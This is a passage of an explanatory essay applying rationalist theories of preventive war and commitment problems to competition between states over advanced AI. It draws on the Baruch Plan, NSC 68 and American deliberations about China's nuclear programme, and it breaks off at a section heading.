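# Preventive war and binding restraint in the competition for advanced AI

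## Why a state might go to war to stop a rival's rise

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, even though its rival is not about to attack. Historians have traced this reasoning through nearly three thousand years of decisions to go to war, and political scientists have built a formal theory around it. Some analysts now apply that theory to artificial intelligence. They worry that advanced AI could shift military and economic power between states so far and so quickly that a government might attack a rival's AI programme before it matured.

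In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Nobody has yet observed such a war, so any answer relies on theory and on older cases, chiefly nuclear ones. The theory is useful mainly for identifying which facts about an AI project would matter.

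### Prevention and preemption

Political scientists call an attack preemptive only if a state makes it because it believes its rival is about to strike, though people often use the word for any attack that comes first. Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, distinguishes preemptive from preventive war by motive. A state that preempts thinks war is coming whatever it does, and wants the military benefit of striking first. A state that starts a preventive war could have had peace that year and perhaps for many years, but it chooses to fight now because it fears a worse war, or a weaker bargaining position, later.

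Which army moves first is a poor guide to whether a war is preventive. A state that wants a preventive war may prefer to provoke its rival into moving first, so that the rival gets the blame. On the interpretation Levy follows, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block the growth of Russian power but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

Levy also limits prevention to the use of military force to avert an expected loss of relative military power, whether in a full war or in a limited strike such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Arming, finding allies and covert action may serve the same purpose, but he counts them as alternatives to preventive war. An air raid on a rival's data centres would therefore count as prevention, while a covert cyber operation that sabotaged the rival's work probably would not, although the motive and much of the calculation would be the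 same.

### Why war is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that a state's expectation of gaining from a war does little to explain why it fights. War harms both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting would produce and keep what it would destroy. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show why they failed to reach such an agreement.

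In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if state A would win everything with probability p, and war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, then both prefer any division that gives A between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and it widens as the costs of war rise.

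Fearon gives two main reasons why bargains can still fail. One is private information. If both players in the example feel certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 satisfies both. They could in principle share what they know, but each has reason to bluff, and proof may require giving up an advantage. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not show Russia how good its forces and plans were without making them less effective. Uncertainty about a hidden weapons programme can also prevent a bargain.

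The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but at least one would have an incentive to break it later and no world government can enforce it. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, are also commitment problems. Two claimants could avoid the losses of war by drawing lots with the same odds that war would give them, but they don't because the loser may not honour the draw.

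### How a shift in power defeats the bargain

Preventive war results from a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength against its rival, so the two states fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to war.

Fearon sets it out as a sequence. The rising state wins a war with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability, p₂, from tomorrow onwards. Once it is stronger it will demand as much as it can without provoking a fight, and the declining state will have to give way. The declining state can see this coming. Today it compares a war on present odds with a settlement that may be generous now and will be poor for ever after. The most the rising state can do to buy peace is to hand over everything in dispute today. If even that falls short of what the declining state expects from fighting, it attacks. In Fearon's model this happens when

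δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the declining state's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight both sides put on the next period relative to the present one.

In this account, war can happen without a mistake or an unusually aggressive government. The two states agree about who would win, and each knows what the other wants. The declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon again uses 1914 as his example. Russia might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that it would show restraint in the Balkans once its army had grown. But Austria would have given way there to a stronger Russia, and Russia would have pressed its advantage whatever it had earlier intended. The promise was not worth making because it plainly could not be enforced.

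Powell put the result in a more general form. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each state can secure for itself by fighting from time t onwards, and let B be the value of everything there is to divide. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much the rising state's power grows in one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each state has taken what it could get by force. If the states are very patient and war permanently destroys a fraction d of the stakes, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the stronger state's chance of victory. A shift of more than 25 percentage points meets this condition if war destroys a fifth of the stakes, but no shift is large enough if war destroys half.

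The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. A shift of 40 points in one period may exceed the surplus, while the same shift spread over twenty periods may never do so, because the rising state can keep making concessions to its rival as the shift proceeds.

Better information does not solve this kind of problem. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which moved closer to war as it learned more about Hitler because it became convinced that he was an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. If inspectors established exactly how near a rival was to AGI, their findings might calm a government that had overestimated the danger, but they might equally alarm one that had underestimated it.

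Fearon suggests that a rising state could help avert war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed its neighbours to gain some too, as a way of reducing their reason to attack it. Limits that a state accepts on its own AI programme would work in the same way, provided the rival could see them and the state could not quickly undo them.

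Preemption is closely related to preventive war. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can credibly promise not to. A state that negotiates when it could strike gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and Powell points out that this is itself a sudden shift in power.

Powell also describes how preventive war can occur without a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely and still prefer to fight, because deterrence year after year costs more than a war that would remove the threat. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In a letter to his secretary of state, he worried that the cost of permanent superiority "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A state could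 reason the same way if an AI race absorbed a large and growing part of its national income.

The preventive motive is common in history. The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But Levy can think of no case in which the motive was enough to cause a war by itself. Fearon does not claim that it was enough even in 1914, when German leaders seem at first to have hoped that Russia would back down. Shifts in power also do not always lead to war. Britain did not fight the United States as American power overtook its own, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in fighting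 is close to a matter of chance. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying when war is a danger than for predicting whether it will happen.

### A worked illustration

A small model shows how the pieces fit together. It is an illustration, simpler than Fearon's or Powell's, and its numbers are invented. Two states contest stakes worth 1 in every period: territory, trade terms, influence over third countries. One of them is in decline and must decide today whether to attack. Six quantities enter its decision:

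- p is the share of the stakes it would win by fighting now.
- Δ is how much of that share it expects to lose later if its rival's power grows as feared.
- s is the chance that the feared shift is real.
- q is the chance that an attack would stop it.
- c is the cost of the war, which the state pays once, in the period of the attack. A cost of 2 equals two periods' worth of the entire stakes.
- δ is the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one.

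If the declining state waits, the rival can offer it at most the whole of the stakes today, which is worth 1. Afterwards, the rival concedes only the share that the declining state could then win by fighting, which is p − sΔ on average.

If the state attacks, it gets p − c today. Later it keeps p unless the shift was real and the attack failed to stop it, in which case its share falls by Δ. Its average later share is therefore p − s(1 − q)Δ.

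Attacking therefore loses 1 − p + c today and gains q·s·Δ in every later period. A gain of 1 in every later period is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Putting the two together, an attack pays when

q·s·δ·Δ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c)

In this example, p = 0.6, Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. The declining state is slightly stronger than its rival now, expects its share of the stakes to fall to a tenth, and cares a good deal about the future. The table gives the value that q·s must exceed, and what this means for a government that is 80 per cent sure the shift is real.

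| Cost of war, c | q·s must exceed | If s = 0.8, q must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 0.13 | about 0.17 |
| 2 | about 0.53 | about 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.2 (impossible) | no attack pays |

In this example, the stakes across all periods, including the current one, are worth a total of 10. When the cost of war is low, a state may attack even if it doubts both that its intelligence is right and that its bombers would succeed. At a cost of 2, it needs to be fairly confident of both. Above a cost of 4.1, no degree of confidence is enough to justify an attack.

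The expected loss Δ and the discount factor δ matter as much. If Δ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, even a war with c = 0.2 is worth fighting only when q·s is above 0.67. If δ also falls to 0.5, so that the next period counts half as much as this one, that war is never worth fighting.

These figures assume that a failed attack costs as much as a successful one and leaves the state no worse off later than if it had waited, which is optimistic about failure. They also assume that a successful attack stops the rival for good. If the rival instead rebuilds after three periods, the threshold at c = 0.2 rises from 0.13 to about 0.49, and at c = 2 no attack is worthwhile.

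Different assumptions about the losses from war can strengthen or weaken the case for attacking. Fearon lets the rising state make harsher demands later, leaving the declining state with only what it would have after the losses of another war. This makes waiting look worse, and in the example an attack that is certain to succeed against a certain threat would be worthwhile for losses of up to 5. Powell assumes that war permanently destroys part of the stakes. A patient state can treat a one-time loss as small compared with a long future, but it can't do the same with a permanent loss, and lasting damage better describes a nuclear war. The thresholds in the table are best read as showing how the quantities trade off.

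### What the quantities would mean for an AI project

AI affects the argument most strongly through Δ, the size of the shift. AGI as defined above might raise a country's economic output and military research without overturning the balance of power. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, alarms strategists more. They fear that it could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. In the model, the declining state would then lose nearly all of its share, so Δ would be close to p.

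A decisive strategic advantage would also make the commitment problem about as bad as it can be. Governments usually keep agreements partly because other states can punish cheating by cutting trade or forming hostile alliances. A state with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from such punishment. Even if it sincerely promised beforehand to share the benefits of its AI, its rivals could rely only on its goodwill.

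How long the lead lasts also matters. Levy expects a shift that looks permanent to provoke war more readily than one that looks temporary. For AI, the size and duration of the shift depend on the first-mover advantage, the extra benefit of developing a technology before a rival does. Δ is small or brief if the second state to build AGI can still get most of the benefits a year later, but large and lasting if the first can use its AI to improve its AI and pull steadily away. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

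That uncertainty is about s, which is unusually hard to estimate for AI. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory to conflict between people and AI systems, not between states, but two of the technical features it relies on would also be problems for governments. AI capabilities are difficult to measure, so a government might see a foreign programme's data centres from orbit and still not know what the systems inside them could do. Capabilities may also jump, because steady increases in data and computing power sometimes produce sudden new abilities. Jumps matter for Powell's condition because they compress a shift into a short time and leave little room for gradual concessions.

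To assess q, Levy asks whether a limited strike would degrade the rival's capability and how soon the rival could rebuild. An AI programme's data centres are good targets because they are large, expensive and hard to hide, and they need a great deal of electricity. Its trained models and expertise would be much harder to destroy, since the owner can copy a model file to another site and the researchers would still know how they made it. An attack before the decisive training work was complete might delay the rival, but an attack after the model existed might achieve very little. A government therefore has a reason to strike early, when its estimate of s is at its weakest.

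The cost c depends mainly on whom the state would attack. A country with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, can make c enormous. Second-strike capability also affects Δ. If the declining state's own nuclear forces would survive anything a superintelligent adversary could devise, the adversary's lead would not give it a decisive strategic advantage, and there would be less to prevent. Much of the disagreement about preventive war over AI is about whether advanced AI could find and disable such forces, or defend against them.

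Preventive war can do harm beyond the battlefield. Levy cites Scott Silverstone's argument that Britain and France held back from war with Germany in 1936 partly because they feared that even a victory would leave an unstable and illegitimate political order. Levy also quotes Bismarck's view that preventive war was "like suicide for fear of death".

The remaining quantities are p, the state's strength today, and δ, its patience. Elected leaders may give little weight to the future, since they answer for a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. But Levy cites some evidence from psychology that people take larger risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. A leader who believes the country is about to lose its independence may gamble on war even when waiting would be better by an ordinary calculation.

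### The security dilemma

Each side's rise is partly a response to the other's, although the discussion so far has taken the rival's rise as given. In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, traces the dilemma to international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, and examines when it is less severe. Cooperation is more likely when being cheated does little harm, cheating brings little gain, and each side expects the other to cooperate. Geography and technology also matter because they affect whether defence has the advantage over attack and whether a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one.

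The second feature is troublesome for AI. A country can build fortifications that plainly cannot be used to invade anyone, but a general-purpose AI system that finds weaknesses in its owner's computer networks for repair can also find them in other people's. The same data centre may serve hospitals one day and weapons designers the next. A government could therefore build up its AI programme for entirely defensive reasons and have no easy way to prove it. Each side also has to plan without knowing whether AI will favour attack or defence overall.

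Fearon accepts that such conditions may foster arms races but denies that they explain war by themselves, since frightened states still have good reason to look for a bargain. In the model, the security dilemma contributes to war because each round of competition can make the shift in power that one side or the other fears larger and faster.

### Restraint and its price

The obvious remedy for a commitment problem is binding restraint, which here means limits on a state's own AI development that it has accepted as an obligation and that others can check or enforce. Verification is how the parties check that others are keeping the agreement. If such restraint worked, it would reduce Δ and therefore the rival's motive to attack.

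A binding agreement would reduce a state's sovereignty, because accepting a rule, an inspector or an outside enforcer means giving up some authority, secrecy or freedom of action. Agreements differ in how firmly they bind, how precise they are, and how much power they give a third party to interpret and apply the rules. Governments often choose softer versions, which are easier to conclude, leave room to adapt to surprises and intrude less on sovereignty. That is sensible for most subjects, but with advanced AI, a rival fears the very powers that a soft agreement lets a government keep, such as the right to interpret its own promise or to keep inspectors out of certain buildings. Inspectors may also learn military or commercial secrets, so a state that opens its data centres takes a risk.

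A state that fears a rival's rise can race, attack or accept outside control, and each choice reduces one danger but raises another. "Stability dilemma" is a working name for this problem, not an established term. Racing makes the state less likely to fall behind, but it gives the rival a stronger motive for preventive war. Attacking may stop the shift in power, but it may also fail or lead to a larger war. Accepting outside control can reassure the rival, but it leaves the state exposed if the rival cheats or the enforcer proves weak or partial. The nuclear cases and the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 both test under what conditions such a state can find a course whose new dangers are smaller than the one it removes, and what would make the rival believe that the state will keep to it.

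## The American nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945–1950

Between August 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the officials who ran its wartime science, never expected the monopoly to last. In September 1944, ten months before the first test, they estimated the American and British lead at three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

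The United States was therefore the declining state in the preventive-war model, although it was still far ahead. It could fight to keep the monopoly, race to stay in front, or trade the monopoly for international control. Americans argued for all three, and in June 1946 their government formally proposed international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They chose it because great powers have rarely discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and because influential Americans seriously considered giving up the monopoly.

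### The American offer

The offer began as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which went to the State Department in March 1946. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted it. They thought inspection alone would fail because uranium mines and reactors also have civilian uses, so if nations ran them, inspectors would have to judge what each owner intended.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the raw material and run every dangerous plant, so any dangerous plant it did not run would be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries so that no state would have them all if the scheme collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment.

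Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to represent the United States at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, kept much of this and added penalties. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, control would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The nations would agree a charter that set out the Authority's powers and the stages by which it would take control.
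2. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. Its staff would need free access to every country.
3. It would manage every plant that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and own the product. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because it would have to understand bombs in order to recognise a secret attempt to make one. Nations could run research reactors, and to some extent power plants, under licence.
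4. Once this system was working and the nations had fixed punishments for violations, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and tell the Authority how to produce atomic energy.

Punishment was the most contentious part of the plan. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed, so each of them could block its own punishment. Baruch demanded that no veto protect a country that broke an atomic agreement. He argued that the Council could not spend months in debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Most of the American press approved of the speech, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately thought the veto clause unrealistic.

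### The Soviet answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that started with the elimination of atomic weapons, the last step in Baruch's. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled the plan's terms home that evening. Governments would promise not to use or make atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing stocks within three months. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would consider how to police production and what sanctions to apply.

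The National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* describes a Soviet proposal that left enforcement to governments, each of which would pass a law within six months to punish violations severely. In July, Gromyko repeated that nations should punish violators within their own borders, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. Another delegate, van Kleffens, responded by listing earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. Gromyko's first speech stressed unanimity but did not explicitly address the veto. The Soviet government later insisted that the veto apply to any system of control.

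On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report that followed the main American principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to a Soviet telegram of 19 December (Wilson Center 1946), the majority had told Gromyko that a ban alone could neither ensure peaceful use nor protect the countries that obeyed it, so it had to be part of a treaty with a full system of control. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* shows that Gromyko was still asking for an early ban as the Commission finished its work. No such treaty could work without the Soviet Union, so the abstentions had the effect of a veto.

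### Who would bear the risk

Each government could now claim to have offered to abolish the bomb, but each proposal placed the early risks on the other side. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would disclose its uranium while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. They would have had to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could withdraw after the uranium survey having lost very little.

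Gromyko's draft reversed the risk, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check whether the Soviet Union was still trying to build one. Both plans had a commitment problem, since nothing could force the United States to disarm after it had its survey, or the Soviet Union to open up to inspection after the United States had disarmed.

Inspection also threatened Soviet sovereignty more than American sovereignty. The United States had already published an official account of the bomb project, and the Soviet secret police had printed 30,000 copies in translation. Americans still had secrets to protect, including how few bombs they had. But Soviet leaders had reason to fear that inspectors would weaken the regime's hold on the country and show American bombers where to go. American planners badly lacked information about targets, so a survey intended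 to reduce the danger of war would have made a preventive attack more likely to succeed.

Both countries would lose the veto, but the Soviet Union had much more reason to expect punishment because the United States and its allies dominated the Security Council. The physicist D.V. Skobeltsyn, a Soviet scientific adviser, thought that any controlling organisation would probably be American in reality. Wallace, Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought that Baruch was fighting over something worthless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council's rules said. They were probably right about the military value of the veto, but a vote to punish would still have given an attack on the Soviet Union a legal standing that it otherwise lacked.

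The United States would have made its largest concession at the end of the plan, when it gave up its atomic bombs. After demobilisation, the Soviet army still had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers had fewer than 800,000 soldiers on the European mainland. Many American officials relied on the bomb to make up the difference, and a treaty that covered only atomic weapons would have left the Soviet advantage in troops in place.

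### Could any version have passed?

Baruch is easy to blame. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report, appointed advisers who knew little about atomic matters, and praised abolishing the veto so publicly that he left himself little room to compromise. The consultants who wrote the earlier report believed it could work. A milder proposal that halted bomb production earlier might at least have tested Soviet intentions.

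Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have rescued international control. They call its failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, opposed foreign inspectors, and believed he could catch up. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Few American officials looked more than a decade ahead, and many were sure the United States would win any race within that time. By the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

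Their most general argument is that inspection thorough enough to assure the Americans that there was no secret programme would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. This would have been a problem even under a less suspicious leader than Stalin. The argument is hard to confirm from the history, because neither the Baruch Plan nor Gromyko's draft offered the small, simultaneous steps that might have tested it.

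Zaidi and Dafoe think several changes could have produced international control, all of them large. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position, perhaps under new leaders if Stalin had died in 1945. The two countries might have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or policymakers might have worried far more about a long arms race. Rough equality in nuclear and conventional forces would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find, which fits the later arms treaties between the two countries. Finally, the United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by attack or coercion. They acknowledge that this analysis rests on a single case and on limited Soviet sources.

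Zaidi and Dafoe are also cautious about the comparison with AI. Private companies develop AI and already sell it widely, while governments controlled early nuclear technology. Outsiders can detect nuclear tests. A secure second-strike capability limits what further nuclear weapons add, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops bringing a strategic advantage. Politicians in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to two cities, but AI may give no such warning before governments have to act. These differences suggest that AI would be harder to control. On the other hand, they judge that the United States and the Soviet Union had more directly opposed interests, and knew less about each other, than the great powers of 2021.

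The conflict between inspection and security probably applies to AI too. But satellites can already find large data centres, so governments would worry less about revealing targets and more about losing secrets.

### The advocates of preventive war

Some Americans and Britons wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. According to Gentile, the idea was widespread among military planners, but leaders often spoke of it cryptically because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to destroy Soviet atomic plants with atomic bombs unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan.

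The philosopher Bertrand Russell held a similar view, though scholars have argued ever since about how to describe it. In October 1945, before the Baruch Plan was proposed, he wrote that if the Soviet Union refused to join an international confederation, the conditions for a justifiable war would exist and a pretext would be easy to find. A man who heard one of his later speeches remembered him concluding that America had to attack before the Soviets had the bomb.

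Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes an unconditional call for war, now or soon, from the conditional one he attributes to Russell, that the West ought to wage war unless the Soviet Union agrees, under threat, to international control. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, answers that Russell wanted to threaten war to prevent it. Perkins replies that he does not much care about the label as long as people understand the content. They also disagree about whether Russell's estimate of how likely the Soviets were to comply partly excuses him, which Blitz discusses in *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*.

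Russell made the dispute harder to settle. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied that it was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it", according to The Spectator (1996). Blitz thinks Russell misdescribed his earlier position. But some of Russell's contemporaries had also understood his statements as more than a conditional threat. In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which he was president, voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on "the desirability of a preventive war", as Bone records in *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51*.

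John von Neumann, the mathematician who had helped design the bomb, attached no condition to a preventive attack. Life magazine's 1957 obituary reports that he asked in 1950 why anyone who would bomb the Soviets tomorrow should not do it today. The remark is secondhand, but it expresses the preventive motive clearly.

Officials who spoke publicly about preventive war were rebuked. In August 1950, two months after the Korean War began, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disavowed his remarks. Days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to. Yet preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common in the government and the armed forces until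 about 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found in his 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"*. The title refers to an advantage that loses value the longer its owner waits.

### What the bombs could do

Russell's threat and von Neumann's attack both needed an arsenal that could defeat the Soviet Union or at least end its atomic programme, and the United States did not have one. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Soviet atomic plants were widely scattered, and American planners knew so little about the Soviet Union that they had great difficulty choosing targets.

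Even a strike limited to the Soviet atomic plants would probably have led to a general war. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that the Soviet army would then have occupied much of Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They estimate millions of Soviet deaths, hundreds of thousands or even millions among America's allies, and tens of thousands of American deaths in combat, though they admit these figures are crude.

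More bombs did not solve the problem quickly. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a committee to work out what an atomic air offensive would achieve. According to Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, the committee concluded in May 1949 that the Soviet Union would not lose the war even if atomic bombs hit seventy of its cities. The Joint Chiefs wrote that conclusion into their next emergency war plan, Offtackle.

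American policymakers also felt little urgency while the monopoly lasted. The Pincher war plans assumed that it would probably continue until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed the Soviets could not build a bomb quickly because their industry was too crude and their uranium too poor. Many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

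### Why NSC 68 rejected war

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended that confidence. From February to April 1950, Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the small team that drafted *NSC 68*, a National Security Council review of American strategy. By then he thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn, according to *America's Cold Warrior*.

Nitze's team believed that power was shifting quickly against the United States. They expected the Soviet Union to be able to deliver a heavy surprise atomic attack within four or five years. In a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprints, they took 200 Soviet bombs as the critical number. If about half of those hit their targets in the United States, they would damage the country seriously.

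NSC 68, completed in April 1950, compared four courses: continuing existing policy, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and rapidly building up political, economic and military strength. It conceded that advocates of war had a powerful argument from history, since free countries might not mobilise fully without a war. But it argued that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take most or all of Eurasia. It held that any later victory would come too late to save the free institutions of Western Europe.

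Nitze's team also objected on moral and political grounds. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Europe, would doubt that the war was just, so the victors would struggle to build an international order that others accepted. The team rejected preventive war but kept the option of preemption, meaning a strike against an enemy whose own attack was on its way or about to begin.

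NSC-68 also ruled out the policy that Russell and Eliot had wanted, stating that the United States was not prepared to threaten to use its atomic superiority to coerce the Soviet Union into an agreement. It did not recommend a version of the Baruch Plan either, because atomic control would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders might accept control, invade Western Europe with conventional forces, and leave the Americans rushing to rebuild their bombs. NSC-68 therefore called for an agreement on conventional forces at the same time. Effective control would also require the Soviet Union to open up so much that its system would have to change. Having rejected war and set aside restraint for the time being, NSC-68 recommended a build-up, which meant racing.

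In the preventive-war model, the main restraint on the United States was a low q, the chance that an attack would stop the shift in power. Nitze's team expected a very large shift, and after August 1949 it was clearly real. But the United States had too few bombs and knew too little about where to drop them. An attack that left the Soviet army intact would also have led to the loss of Western Europe, so c, the cost of war, was very high. Before 1949, the belief that the Soviet bomb was years away had also weakened the motive to attack. Moral objections mattered too, though they can enter the model only as part of c. They might have been enough to prevent an attack that was likely to succeed, but this was never tested. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a strike could have become a realistic option if policymakers had been more alarmed by Soviet progress and had known more about where the Soviet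 plants were.

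## Nuclear programmes that were attacked or spared: China, Iraq and Iran

When NSC 68 rejected war with the Soviet Union, American planners barely knew where the Soviet atomic plants were. Ten years later they had spy planes and satellites. By then China was approaching the bomb, and it was much weaker than the Soviet Union and had recently lost Soviet technical help. Officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered attacking the Chinese programme in 1963 and 1964, but Johnson decided against it. Governments later chose to attack Iraq in 1981 and 2003, and Iran in 2025.

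### The options against China

Mao Zedong authorised a full nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. He gave his reason a year later: "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing" (Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s".

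McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed the discussions of preventive action as talk without serious planning. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, found in declassified papers that the planning was real. In February 1963 Paul Nitze, who had led the team that drafted NSC 68 and now worked at the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States might persuade or force China to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. In April they sent him a long list. Beyond diplomacy and propaganda, it included:

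- sabotage, infiltration or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists, who ruled Taiwan
- a naval blockade
- a South Korean invasion of North Korea, to put pressure on China's border
- conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants
- a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected Chinese target.

General LeMay, who had favoured force against the Soviet programme, signed the covering memo. The memo called overt force unrealistic because China might not keep to a treaty it had signed under threat. This was again a commitment problem, since an attack or blockade could not ensure that China kept its promise afterwards.

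The Pentagon still asked for a conventional air attack plan, and the chiefs completed one in December 1963. The plan required many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same plants.

In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington and asked for aircraft and technical help for a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, a nuclear site deep in northern China, without losing the planes. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961, which he thought had relied more on hope than on realistic appraisal. The two governments set up a group to study raids, but its records remain unavailable.

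### The approach to Moscow

Kennedy hoped that the Soviet Union, which was quarrelling openly with China, would help. The Joint Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the dispute escalated or China quickly gave in. One Pentagon official drafted a sequence of joint steps that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with American and Soviet aircraft bombing the Chinese plants.

Bundy raised the subject with Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin in May 1963. Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan for a NATO missile force that would give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions. Kennedy was willing to consider trading that plan away, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it.

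In July, Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a limited test ban. He told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev agreed to the test ban but would not discuss measures against China, arguing that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. Burr and Richelson think he may also have feared losing standing among communist parties if they learned he had discussed such measures with the Americans.

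Soviet views changed too late to help Kennedy's plan. In August 1969, during border fighting with China, the Soviet Union itself threatened action against China's nuclear sites. Historians do not know whether it meant to carry out the threat.

### Why Washington held back

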